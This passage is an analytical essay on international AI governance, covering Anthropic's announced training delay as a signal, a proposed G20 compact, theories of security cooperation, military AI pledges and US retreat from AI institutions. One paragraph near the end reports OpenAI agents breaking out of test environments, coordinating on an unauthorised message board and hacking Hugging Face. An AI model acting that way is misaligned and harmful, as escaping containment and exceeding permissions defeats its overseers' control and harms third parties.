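The most discussed recent candidate for a costly signal came from a company. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

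The effect on AI progress looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated that the announced six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. The figure is low because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks the model behind the estimate slightly understates the effect.

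A signal can be informative even if it does little good directly, because its informativeness depends on how much the sender gives up. But if the delay hardly slows Anthropic's research, the company probably isn't giving up much of its position in the race either. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently weren't alarmed, but this is weak evidence because Anthropic had been listed for just 11 days and share prices move for many reasons.

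An insincere company might have made the same announcement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of initial training and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators offer a better check. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with some who have access much like that of its own employees. If they confirmed that the run had been ready in November and that the company held it back, outsiders would have much more reason to believe the announcement.

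Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for research on improving AI capabilities during the first 14 days after training. This resembles CSET's instalment costs, because the company gives up two weeks of such use with every new model. Lifland considers the wait more significant than the training delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept up the wait while AI took over more of the research, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

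Critics wanted much more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the plan to driving near a cliff in fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 85. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had responded to earlier slowdowns by calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", according to Fortune (2026). Both were concerned more with safety than with whether companies were sincere, but Adler's proposal would also help with sincerity, because verifiable rules would let rivals distinguish a company that is really waiting from one that only says it is.

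The delay is unlikely to reassure Beijing. Lifland favours pausing AI research partly to show China that the United States is serious, then trying hard to negotiate an international slowdown. But one company can't commit the United States to anything, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was being careful but still meant to keep its lead. The delay is more likely to influence other American companies. Amodei expects good practices to spread among them because they compete for staff who care about safety, and that could happen even if the delay is a poor signal.

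### The Manchester Compact

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four aims, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

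As they stand, these aims would score about the same as the Bletchley declaration. The G20 can easily agree on texts like this. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all its members, including China and Russia, backed an American text on AI in September 2026. The objectives of the G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) are voluntary, and many concern training and jobs. Since governments that distrust each other this much all signed at once, the text probably required little of them.

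Burnham's second and third aims would be the easiest to turn into more than talk. "Quick to report" would need a deadline in hours and a definition of an incident. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, already offers a model. "Independent experts" would need a right of access, and someone other than the developer would have to choose them. A government with a secret programme would lose much more from these changes than one with nothing to hide, so agreeing to them would be some evidence that a government has no such programme. The British AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December.

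Britain has also made its own commitments. Its latest budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The spending is a real cost, but much of it protects Britain, which a government with no interest in international restraint would also want. A domestic law on frontier AI would be a stronger signal, because Google DeepMind is based in London and the government would risk driving investment away. Burnham has chosen to seek an international agreement first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but other governments will have to trust that Britain is willing to regulate.

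The compact also needs the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues. In March, a longer Chatham House report (2026) had described coordination as close to impossible because both countries put national advantage first, and had advised governments to prepare for a crisis that might change this.

Britain could reduce the risk of going first by making obligations conditional. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it restricted. A similar rule for AI could set the threshold as a share of the world's computing power. On the UN panel's figures, members could reach two-thirds without China but not without the United States. Because China has about 15%, only a threshold above 85% would require both.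 Each could then sign without fear of being bound when the other was not, but each could also block the agreement by staying out. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force.

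## Why economic cooperation comes more easily than security cooperation

The nuclear test ban treaty still lacks its last ratifications after 30 years. Trade rules spread much faster. The GATT grew from 23 members in 1947 to 128 by the end of 1994, and its members cut tariffs over successive rounds of talks. Both groups of governments acted under anarchy, so anarchy alone can't explain the difference. In *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, Charles Lipson (1984) looked for the explanation in what happens to a state when its partner cheats.

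### When one breach can be fatal

A trade agreement and an arms agreement can both be prisoner's dilemmas, but cheating on an arms agreement can do far more damage. If a government breaks a trade agreement with a hidden subsidy, its partner's exporters lose sales, but the partner can retaliate once it discovers the subsidy. A state that secretly builds enough missiles to disarm its rival may leave the rival unable to retaliate. Mearsheimer (1994), in *The False Promise of International Institutions*, draws on Lipson to explain why tit for tat suits trade better than arms. A state using the strategy has to accept occasional losses for the sake of larger gains, and a loss in security might destroy it.

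In the earlier monitoring example, state A got 0 if it held back and B cheated, and it would sign an agreement if it thought B was less than 67% likely to cheat. Suppose A instead gets −97 when it holds back and B cheats. If *b* is the chance that B cheats, signing is worth 3(1 − *b*) − 97*b*, or 3 − 100*b*, to A. This exceeds the 1 point A gets without an agreement only if *b* is below 2%.

A also needs a much better monitor for the arms agreement. With a 30% suspicion of B, it would sign the trade agreement without any monitoring. The better monitor described earlier caught 80% of violations and gave false alarms 10% of the time. Even that would not be enough for the arms agreement, because if it raised no alarm, A's suspicion would fall only to 9%. To get it below 2%, the monitor would have to catch about 96% of violations, and closer monitoring exposes more secrets. Lipson notes that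 opponents of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers, stressed how hard it would be to monitor. In the same decade, trade negotiators made hidden trade barriers more visible to foreign producers, who had a strong incentive to look for them.

A sudden breach can also hurt economic partners. Lipson's main example is the American decision of 15 August 1971 to stop converting dollars into gold. Foreign central banks held dollars they could no longer redeem for gold, but they survived and negotiated new arrangements.

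### Why security regimes are rare

In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis studied how the steps one state takes to protect itself can make others less safe. He showed that states are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm and exploiting others would gain them little. In security matters, often neither condition holds. Jervis also thought that states have trouble judging how much security they have or need. A trade minister can look up last year's exports, but a defence minister has no comparable figure and may ask for more weapons as a precaution.

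Jervis's best example of a security regime was the Concert of Europe, in which the great powers restrained themselves after the Napoleonic Wars because they expected the others to do the same. In *From Balance to Concert*, he counts only three such periods in modern history: 1815 to 1854 (at full strength only until about 1822), 1919 to 1920, and 1945 to 1946. Each followed a major war against a state that had tried to dominate the rest.

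Such a war changes the payoffs. The winners have just learned how destructive fighting is, and they need one another in case the defeated state tries again. After 1815 the great powers agreed to discuss major changes together, and they often promised in treaties not to seek private advantages. When Britain, France and Russia pressed Turkey to accept Greek independence, for example, each renounced any claim to territory or exclusive influence. There were also enough great powers that a cheated state could expect help from the others.

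After 1945 there were only two great powers, and nuclear weapons let each protect itself without the other's cooperation. Dividing Germany also removed their common danger. Even the first concert, the Concert of Europe, weakened as memories of the Napoleonic Wars faded, and Lindley notes that scholars still disagree about how much it did for peace.

The United States and China resemble the two powers of 1945 more than the five of 1815. No third country could make up the loss if one cheated the other on AI, and they have no recent common enemy. An AI crisis of the kind Chatham House told governments to prepare for might give them some of the motive to cooperate that war gave the members of the Concert. But the victors of 1815 could all blame France, whereas Washington and Beijing might well blame each other for an AI disaster.

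### Mearsheimer against Keohane and Martin

Mearsheimer thought that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have minimal influence on what states do, even in economics. He argued that Keohane's school had focused on cheating and neglected relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival. A rival that gains more from a trade deal can spend the difference on its army, so he rejected any neat division between economic and military issues.

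To add relative gains to the basic game, suppose each state subtracts half of its rival's points from its own. Mutual restraint is then worth 1.5 to each state instead of 3, a race is worth 0.5 instead of 1, and racing alone is still worth 5. Under grim trigger, the *d* needed for each state to keep its promise rises from 0.5 to 3.5/4.5, or about 0.78. If each state subtracts all of its rival's points, mutual restraint and a race are both worth 0, so neither state gains from an agreement to restrain themselves.

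In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Martin (1995) also rejected the division between economics and security, but drew the opposite conclusion. Realists expect states to plan for the worst because states can't be sure what others intend. If they are right, an institution that provides reliable information should be especially useful in security. It could also ease worries about relative gains by disclosing, for example, what each ally spends on its forces, although disclosure reassures a state only if the gains are balanced.

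The two sides disagreed about the evidence as well:

| Case | Mearsheimer | Keohane and Martin |
|---|---|---|
| NATO | An American tool; the balance of power kept the peace | Its rules helped keep allied force levels stable, and it outlived the Soviet threat |
| International Energy Agency in the 1979 oil crisis | Failed, although its members were friendly democracies | The theory never claimed that every institution works |
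| European sanctions on Argentina during the 1982 Falklands War | An easy deal that Britain could have made without the European Community | The Community let Britain trade budget concessions for sanctions |

Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that NATO might disintegrate without the Soviet threat and that the European Community would probably weaken. But in 1995 the Community, by then the European Union, admitted Austria, Finland and Sweden, and NATO was studying how to expand. Both developments are hard for his theory to explain. In the Falklands case, he pointed out that the United States helped Britain without belonging to the Community. Keohane and Martin replied that American support came only after the fighting began, and that Japan, also a non-member, took only minor steps.

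Keohane and Martin are more persuasive than their critics in arguing that institutions can matter in security. But NATO and the European Community helped friendly governments work together, so neither case shows that an institution could restrain two rivals. Keohane and Martin accept that institutions would be insignificant in a world of only two states whose interests conflicted completely. Washington and Beijing both want to avoid accidents, so their interests don't conflict completely, but no other state can do much to balance either of them in AI.

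### Allies, adversaries and arms control

In *International Security Institutions*, Duffield distinguishes arrangements that protect members from outsiders, such as alliances and export controls, from those that protect members from one another, such as arms control treaties. Allies usually worry less about relative gains because they don't expect to fight each other.

The case for institutions is strongest among allies. *Imperfect Unions* (Haftendorn, Keohane and Wallander, 1999) presents NATO and other security institutions as essential to understanding how alliances form and expand. Celeste Wallander argues that NATO survived because it had procedures for managing mistrust among its members as well as plans for fighting the Soviet Union. Joint planning, for instance, let each member see what the others' forces were doing. That remained useful after 1991, whereas an alliance with only war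 plans would have lost its purpose.

Arms control is a harder test, and the results are mixed. Duffield reports that American-Soviet treaties rarely made either side change its planned programmes substantially. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more ambitious, but its members often broke it. The United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences when it no longer suited American plans.

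The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is the best counterexample. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under inspection, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. A state preoccupied with relative gains would have been very unlikely to sign it. But the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no replacement in force.

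Rivals have also made agreements that reduce accidents without changing the balance of power. A 1972 agreement set rules for American and Soviet warships to avoid dangerous encounters, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. Jervis gives similar credit to the consultative commission the two countries set up that year. In some cases one side stopped or changed an activity that worried the other, and in others the two sides established through the commission's talks that a suspicious activity was allowed.

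### One model, several uses

A single AI model can write software for a bank, help a biologist plan experiments and search an enemy's networks for weaknesses. Governments therefore have trouble treating AI purely as a trade issue. Roberts and colleagues point to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which moves technology between the two sectors, and to American fears of what China could gain from it. A better commercial model may also be a better military one, which is a very direct form of Mearsheimer's argument about economic strength.

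In the chip trade, the US and Chinese governments are already giving up gains from trade to avoid strengthening or depending on a rival. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence, according to AsiaOne. He added that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry.

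Security concerns also limit what China and the United States could agree to on AI safety. Chatham House argues that China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes borrowing from nuclear controls. Under one of his schemes, countries could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. He argues that chips should be easier to control than nuclear goods, because many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The scheme would give countries without a chip industry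 a strong reason to join. It would put less pressure on China if China's own chips became good enough, and Belfield acknowledges that it would be less compelling if developers came to need less computing power.

### Civilian rules and military declarations

Governments and companies have cooperated most easily on technical standards. The two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, set up a joint AI committee in 2017. An American organisation ran its secretariat, and its first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei. In December 2023, over a year after the United States restricted chip sales to China, ISO and IEC published a standard for how organisations manage AI. Setting standards is mostly a coordination problem, since companies that want to sell abroad gain from following the same ones.

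The OECD's AI principles spread quickly. Forty-two countries adopted them in May 2019, and the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from them the following month. Governments could accept the same principles and keep very different policies, as the dispute over facial recognition showed.

The Council of Europe convention goes further because it is a binding treaty. It requires parties to keep AI use consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed it the day it opened for signature, in September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. A year after it opened, none of the signatories had ratified it. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, to take effect. Roberts and colleagues had warned that states are slow to ratify the Council's conventions. States that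 took no part in drafting earlier conventions had also refused to join them because they considered the process unrepresentative.

The negotiators made a binding text easier to accept by leaving most security matters out. The convention doesn't cover national defence. A party may also exempt activities that protect its national security, although these must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The EU's AI Act similarly excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a tax office and an army could use the same model under different rules.

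States have made separate declarations on military AI, but none are binding. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. At the first summit, the United States launched a separate political declaration, under which states should test military AI, train its users and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

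| Text | Supporters | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Nearly 60 countries by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | No | No |

Support for REAIM fell as its texts became more specific. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies at A Coruña, even though the text was not binding. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem there a prisoner's dilemma, because governments wanted responsible limits but feared accepting tighter limits than their adversaries. Separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, which began in 2014, work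 by consensus. Their main result in the first decade was 11 non-binding principles.

The pattern fits Lipson's argument, but it may have another cause. Technical standards and limits on weapons are different kinds of game, so standards might be easier to agree on even if armies used them too. Jervis suspected that the degree of conflict matters more than the subject, and that some security issues divide states less than some economic ones do. American and Chinese officials, for example, have found it easier to agree that people should control nuclear weapons than to agree on who may buy a chip.

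### Humans in military decisions

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had extended the principle to other military decisions involving AI. These are agreements between the two main rivals on a sensitive military subject, so they look like exceptions to Lipson's rule.

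The Lima statement required little of either side, though. The United States had already promised in 2022 to keep a human "in the loop" for nuclear launches, and no leader has an obvious reason to let software decide whether to start a nuclear war. Even Soviet planners, who in the 1980s built a system for retaliating after an attack had killed their leaders, rejected a fully automatic version and kept officers in a bunker to make the final decision. If each government would keep humans in control whatever the other did, the statement is closer to what Keohane calls harmony than to cooperation. It may still ease each side's fear that the other has automated its launch decisions.

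The Shenzhen understanding could require more, depending on what the leaders agreed. AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, but also that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A ship's defences would need a person's approval to shoot down a drone under the first wording, but probably not under the second. Xi's reported remarks in Shenzhen were about keeping AI under human control in general, so they don't show which version he accepted.

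Neither government can easily check whether the other complies. Satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer approved a target or whether a software update removed the need for approval. Even when an officer is involved, they may approve whatever the system recommends. In the false alarm over the Chinese cargo ship, people were involved throughout, yet aircraft took off before anyone caught the mistake.

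Because the pledge requires little and can't be verified, it could survive a week in which Washington also tightened its chip controls. Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the pledge, which is plausible for nuclear launches but less so for fast conventional fighting. Suppose a state gains 10 points from the accidents that human approval prevents, but loses 1 point from the delay if its rival also waits for approval and 12 if the rival doesn't. Each state then wants to keep humans in control only as long as it believes the other is doing so. A joint statement can help create that belief, but a false report that the rival had switched to automatic fire could be enough to end it.

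## What happened to AI institutions after the United States changed policy in 2025

A government can weaken an institution by losing interest in it or leaving, even if it breaks no promise. In 2023 and 2024 the United States endorsed the Bletchley declaration, led a UN resolution on AI, signed the Council of Europe convention and hosted the founding of the Network. The administration that took office in January 2025 wanted little to do with international AI governance. If Keohane was right, the remaining members should have found these institutions easier to keep going than they had been to build.

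### Why regimes should outlast the power behind them

Keohane wrote *After Hegemony* partly to explain how cooperation could continue after American dominance declined. One reason he gave was that regimes are harder to create than to maintain, because governments negotiate membership, rules and procedures once. They may therefore keep a regime that they would no longer make the effort to create.

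In the earlier example, a forum for ten governments cost 20 to build, and each of its 45 deals was worth 1 more than it cost to arrange. Suppose the forum also costs 5 to run. If the members lost interest in all but 15 of the deals, the forum would still be worth 15 to them. They would keep it, because running it costs only 5, but they wouldn't build a new one, because building and running it would cost 25. A forum that cost only 2 to build would be much less protected against a loss of interest. Its members would keep it if it was worth more than 5 and build a new one if that was worth more than 7, so they would rarely keep a forum that they wouldn't also build again.

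In Keohane's own cases, as American dominance faded in the 1960s and 1970s, the oil regime collapsed, the monetary regime changed a great deal, and the trade regime held up best.

AI also tests Keohane's argument under different conditions. He was writing about a founder that had lost power, whereas the United States changed its policy toward institutions while keeping its lead in AI. Such a change is arguably harder for an institution to survive, because a powerful government can obstruct the other members as well as withdraw.

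Later researchers studied which institutions last. Wallander called NATO's consultation procedures general assets because members could use them for new purposes, and its war plans specific assets because they served only one. The Network has both kinds. A set of graded answers from one AI model soon loses its value, but sharing code and output logs would be useful for almost any test. A larger staff also seems to help, as Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra found in 2021 that organisations with larger secretariats tended to last longer.

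Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted more than 500 intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 and found that over a third had ceased to exist. External shocks such as wars were a leading cause, and organisations that were new, had few members or lacked a central structure were the most vulnerable. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found about 200 cases since 1945 of a state leaving an organisation. States tended to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or after other states had left. Nationalism was not the main cause.

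An organisation can also survive without achieving much. In 2018 Julia Gray classed about 52% of the regional economic organisations she studied as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which keep operating but make little progress on their mandates.

On these findings, the Network looked fragile in January 2025. It was two months old, had ten members and relied on their staff.

### New names for old institutes

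President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Governments then began to rename their institutions.

| Date | Old name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
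| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| December 2025 | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| By November 2026 | CAISI | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

Britain announced its institute's new name three days after Vance's speech, which suggests American influence, but the name also suited Britain's existing position. Ministers explained it by their own priorities, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had also just refused to sign the Paris statement, partly because it thought the statement did not address national security enough.

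The American government did intend a change of direction. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), members confirmed the Network's new name at the San Diego meeting that the American institute hosted, and Britain became its coordinator.

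Other members kept using the word "safety" for their institutes. Canada and Singapore still had AI safety institutes in July 2026, and Australia announced a new one in November 2025, ten months after the US government changed. The Network still had the same ten members as at its founding, including the United States, according to UK AISI's list in July 2026.

### What Washington kept and what it refused

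In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration supported work among like-minded countries but objected that too many efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" or let Chinese companies shape standards for surveillance, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports. The administration preferred to spread American standards by exporting American technology, which is how Krasner expected powerful states to settle standards.

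American opposition at the UN hardened in stages. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus. The United States appears to have chosen to accept the AI text, since it could have called for a vote. At the same meeting, it called for a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

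A month later at the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The United States then stayed away from the Dialogue's launch, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members, while American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, The Republic reported.

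In January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The list included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, one of the models for the UN's AI panel, but none of the bodies set up specifically for AI. At the end of December 2026 the United States will also leave UNESCO, which produced the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

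| Body or text | American position since January 2025 |
|---|---|
| The Network | Member; hosted the 2025 meeting and supplied the draft for the 2026 guidance |
| International AI Safety Report | Commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but did not back it |
| UN scientific panel | Accepted its creation, then voted against its members |
| UN Global Dialogue | Accepted its creation, then missed the launch |
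| New Delhi declaration | Endorsed |
| G20 | Backed a voluntary text but opposed new AI institutions |
| Dialogue with China | Agreed to regular talks and an incident channel |

The administration has mostly stayed in institutions whose work is technical, voluntary or bilateral, and has resisted those in which nearly every state has a say and which might one day write rules. In New Delhi, for example, Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026), but the administration endorsed a declaration there that created no obligations.

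The United States has stayed in the Network but may not contribute much to it. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of the parent agency has since also served as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the institute had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems.

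Two former officials told ABC News that the institute has also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften its findings to suit AI companies. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the institute more money and prominence. The more immediate problem for the other nine members is that they can't build on results the Americans don't share.

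### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue is the most visible AI forum to grow without American leadership. The idea came from an advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General, which recommended in 2024 that governments create a scientific panel and hold regular policy discussions based on the panel's work. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations that followed.

The first session, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). That is nearly twice as many countries as France invited to the Paris summit. The mandate leaves out military uses of AI, which probably made it easier for so many governments to attend.

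Although attendance was high, the participants' agreement was limited. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on international human rights law. The joint statement by China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan's statement didn't mention human rights either, so the division wasn't simply between the West and everyone else. EJIL: Talk! also found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security.

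Governments came closer to agreement on access to AI technology, which many raised and which fits the UN's development work. Child protection also came up repeatedly. Agreement on either subject would be useful but would do little to restrain a race between the leading developers.

The main product of the Geneva meeting was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published on 8 September. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) presents it as a guide to where governments agreed and where gaps remain. A chairs' summary is easier to produce than a negotiated text because governments don't have to accept each sentence, but it doesn't commit them to anything.

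The second session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities for AI governance. That will be a better test of the Dialogue, because governments will have to decide what they can all accept. If the session produces only another list of topics, the Dialogue will start to resemble the zombie organizations Gray describes, although two meetings would be too few to be confident of that.

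CSIS thinks American rejection substantially reduces the Dialogue's relevance in the near term, because meaningful governance is difficult without the leading owner of the technology. This argument is convincing for limits on dangerous models, but less so for training officials or widening access to computing power, where other countries and companies can contribute. The Dialogue also gives governments a regular place to raise AI at the UN, which they want. In September 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's main debate mentioned AI, compared with five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

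### A partial return to talks

By mid-2026, the American position had begun to soften in places. In June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he said officials were discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, risks to infrastructure and deepfakes, and had not yet decided. The same week, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government review new models before release. The review is voluntary, much like the testing arrangement that companies accepted at Bletchley Park.

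The softening didn't extend to new institutions. On 1 September the United States opened a G20 meeting in North Carolina by urging members not to create any for AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, notes that Washington was asking other governments not to set up bodies that could write rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Canada planned to argue for more attention to safety and public trust.

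Three weeks later, American officials proposed the incident channel to China. By then they had more reason to want one. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The UN's scientific panel described the episode in September, as world leaders gathered in New York. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, at France's invitation. Kratsios repeated the American warning against global governance at the meeting, while other American officials were settling the terms of the channel with Beijing.

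In November, Trump named AI as an area for cooperation with China but warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

These positions can be reconciled. Keohane expected governments to want regimes when they had many deals to make with many partners. For the most dangerous incidents, Washington may think Beijing is the only partner that matters, and a standing forum saves little work when only two governments are negotiating. The administration may want information from Beijing as much as Keohane would expect and still see no need for an organisation to provide it. The return is therefore evidence of demand for cooperation, but not of demand for the institutions that governments built in 2023 and 2024.

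### What the Network's survival proves

The Network's members seem to value at least some of their work together. After the American change of government, they completed a third testing exercise, wrote their first joint guidance and gave Britain a coordinating role. The United States chose to stay despite several chances to leave.

The American government's stated reasons differ somewhat from those the theory emphasises, though. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the institute takes part to promote practices that encourage innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". A government can want influence over test methods without caring much about lower transaction costs or shared information. With this motive, Washington would have less reason to stay if it began to lose arguments.

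Staying in the Network also costs the United States little. The whole American institute costs $10 million a year, and its work with the Network can only be part of that. A government would pay so little even if it valued the Network only slightly, so staying is weak evidence that the United States values it highly. The decision not to withdraw in January 2026 is also weak evidence because officials may not have considered the Network at all. The review behind the 66 withdrawals covered intergovernmental organisations, conventions and treaties, and the Network is a looser arrangement between testing bodies.

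On a more sceptical reading, the members kept the organisation but gave up its purpose. NIST reported that at the founding meeting in 2024 they issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI and spoke of advancing the science of AI safety. By early 2026, AISI said the Network had "re-focused" on the science of evaluation. The guidance that followed explains how to run a test but not how to interpret the result, so an evaluator could follow it and still have no agreed way to say that a model was too dangerous to release.

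The work changed less than the name, however. The 2024 pilot, conducted under the previous administration, had already put methods ahead of findings about particular models. The members had never agreed on a threshold for severe risk, so they had none to abandon. Their methods are also general assets in Wallander's sense, because a good test of hacking ability is useful whether officials call the work safety, security or standards. The members probably did lose the expectation, expressed by several governments at Seoul, that shared testing would lead to shared decisions about risk.

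There is little evidence yet for either reading. The Network had to survive only 18 months between the American change of government and the July 2026 meeting. Suppose a robust organisation has a 3% chance of closing in any year and a fragile one has a 20% chance. An observer who starts out thinking the Network is equally likely to be either should be only 60% sure that it is robust after it survives two years, and would need to see it survive more than 11 years to be 90% sure.

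Keohane's argument is about regimes that would be hard to replace, such as the trade regime with its decades of negotiated tariffs. The Network is harder to compare with these because its members had invested little in it. It began with $11 million in research pledges, some shared code and a few months of staff time. If it had collapsed in 2025, defenders of the theory could have said there was little to preserve. By the same reasoning, the difficulty of replacing it explains little of its survival. A small continuing benefit to its members is a better explanation.

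Better evidence of the Network's resilience would come from a year in which membership was inconvenient. For example, the Network would show more resilience than it has so far if the United States stayed after the other nine members published a test result that embarrassed an American company, or if the others filled the gap after the United States stopped sending staff.

### When partners can't predict Washington

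The American shift may also do harm beyond changes in membership. In *International Regime Uncertainty*, Milner and Voeten (2024) argue that a regime can lower bargaining costs and reduce uncertainty only if its members share expectations about which rules and principles will apply over the next several years. They accept Keohane's point that regimes can survive the decline of a dominant state, but doubt that regimes would survive if people became unsure about all their foundations at once, including which country will lead, what its politics will look like and whether it will still believe in common institutions.

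Milner and Voeten are more concerned with cases in which nobody can list the possible outcomes, let alone put odds on them, than with ordinary political risk. Ordinary risk, such as an election, is easier to handle because a government can estimate the odds of a result and plan for both outcomes. When the outcomes can't be listed, Milner and Voeten expect companies and governments to invest less and deal more with partners they already trust. They also expect more negotiations to fail, because each side finds it harder to judge what the other wants and whether it will keep its promises.

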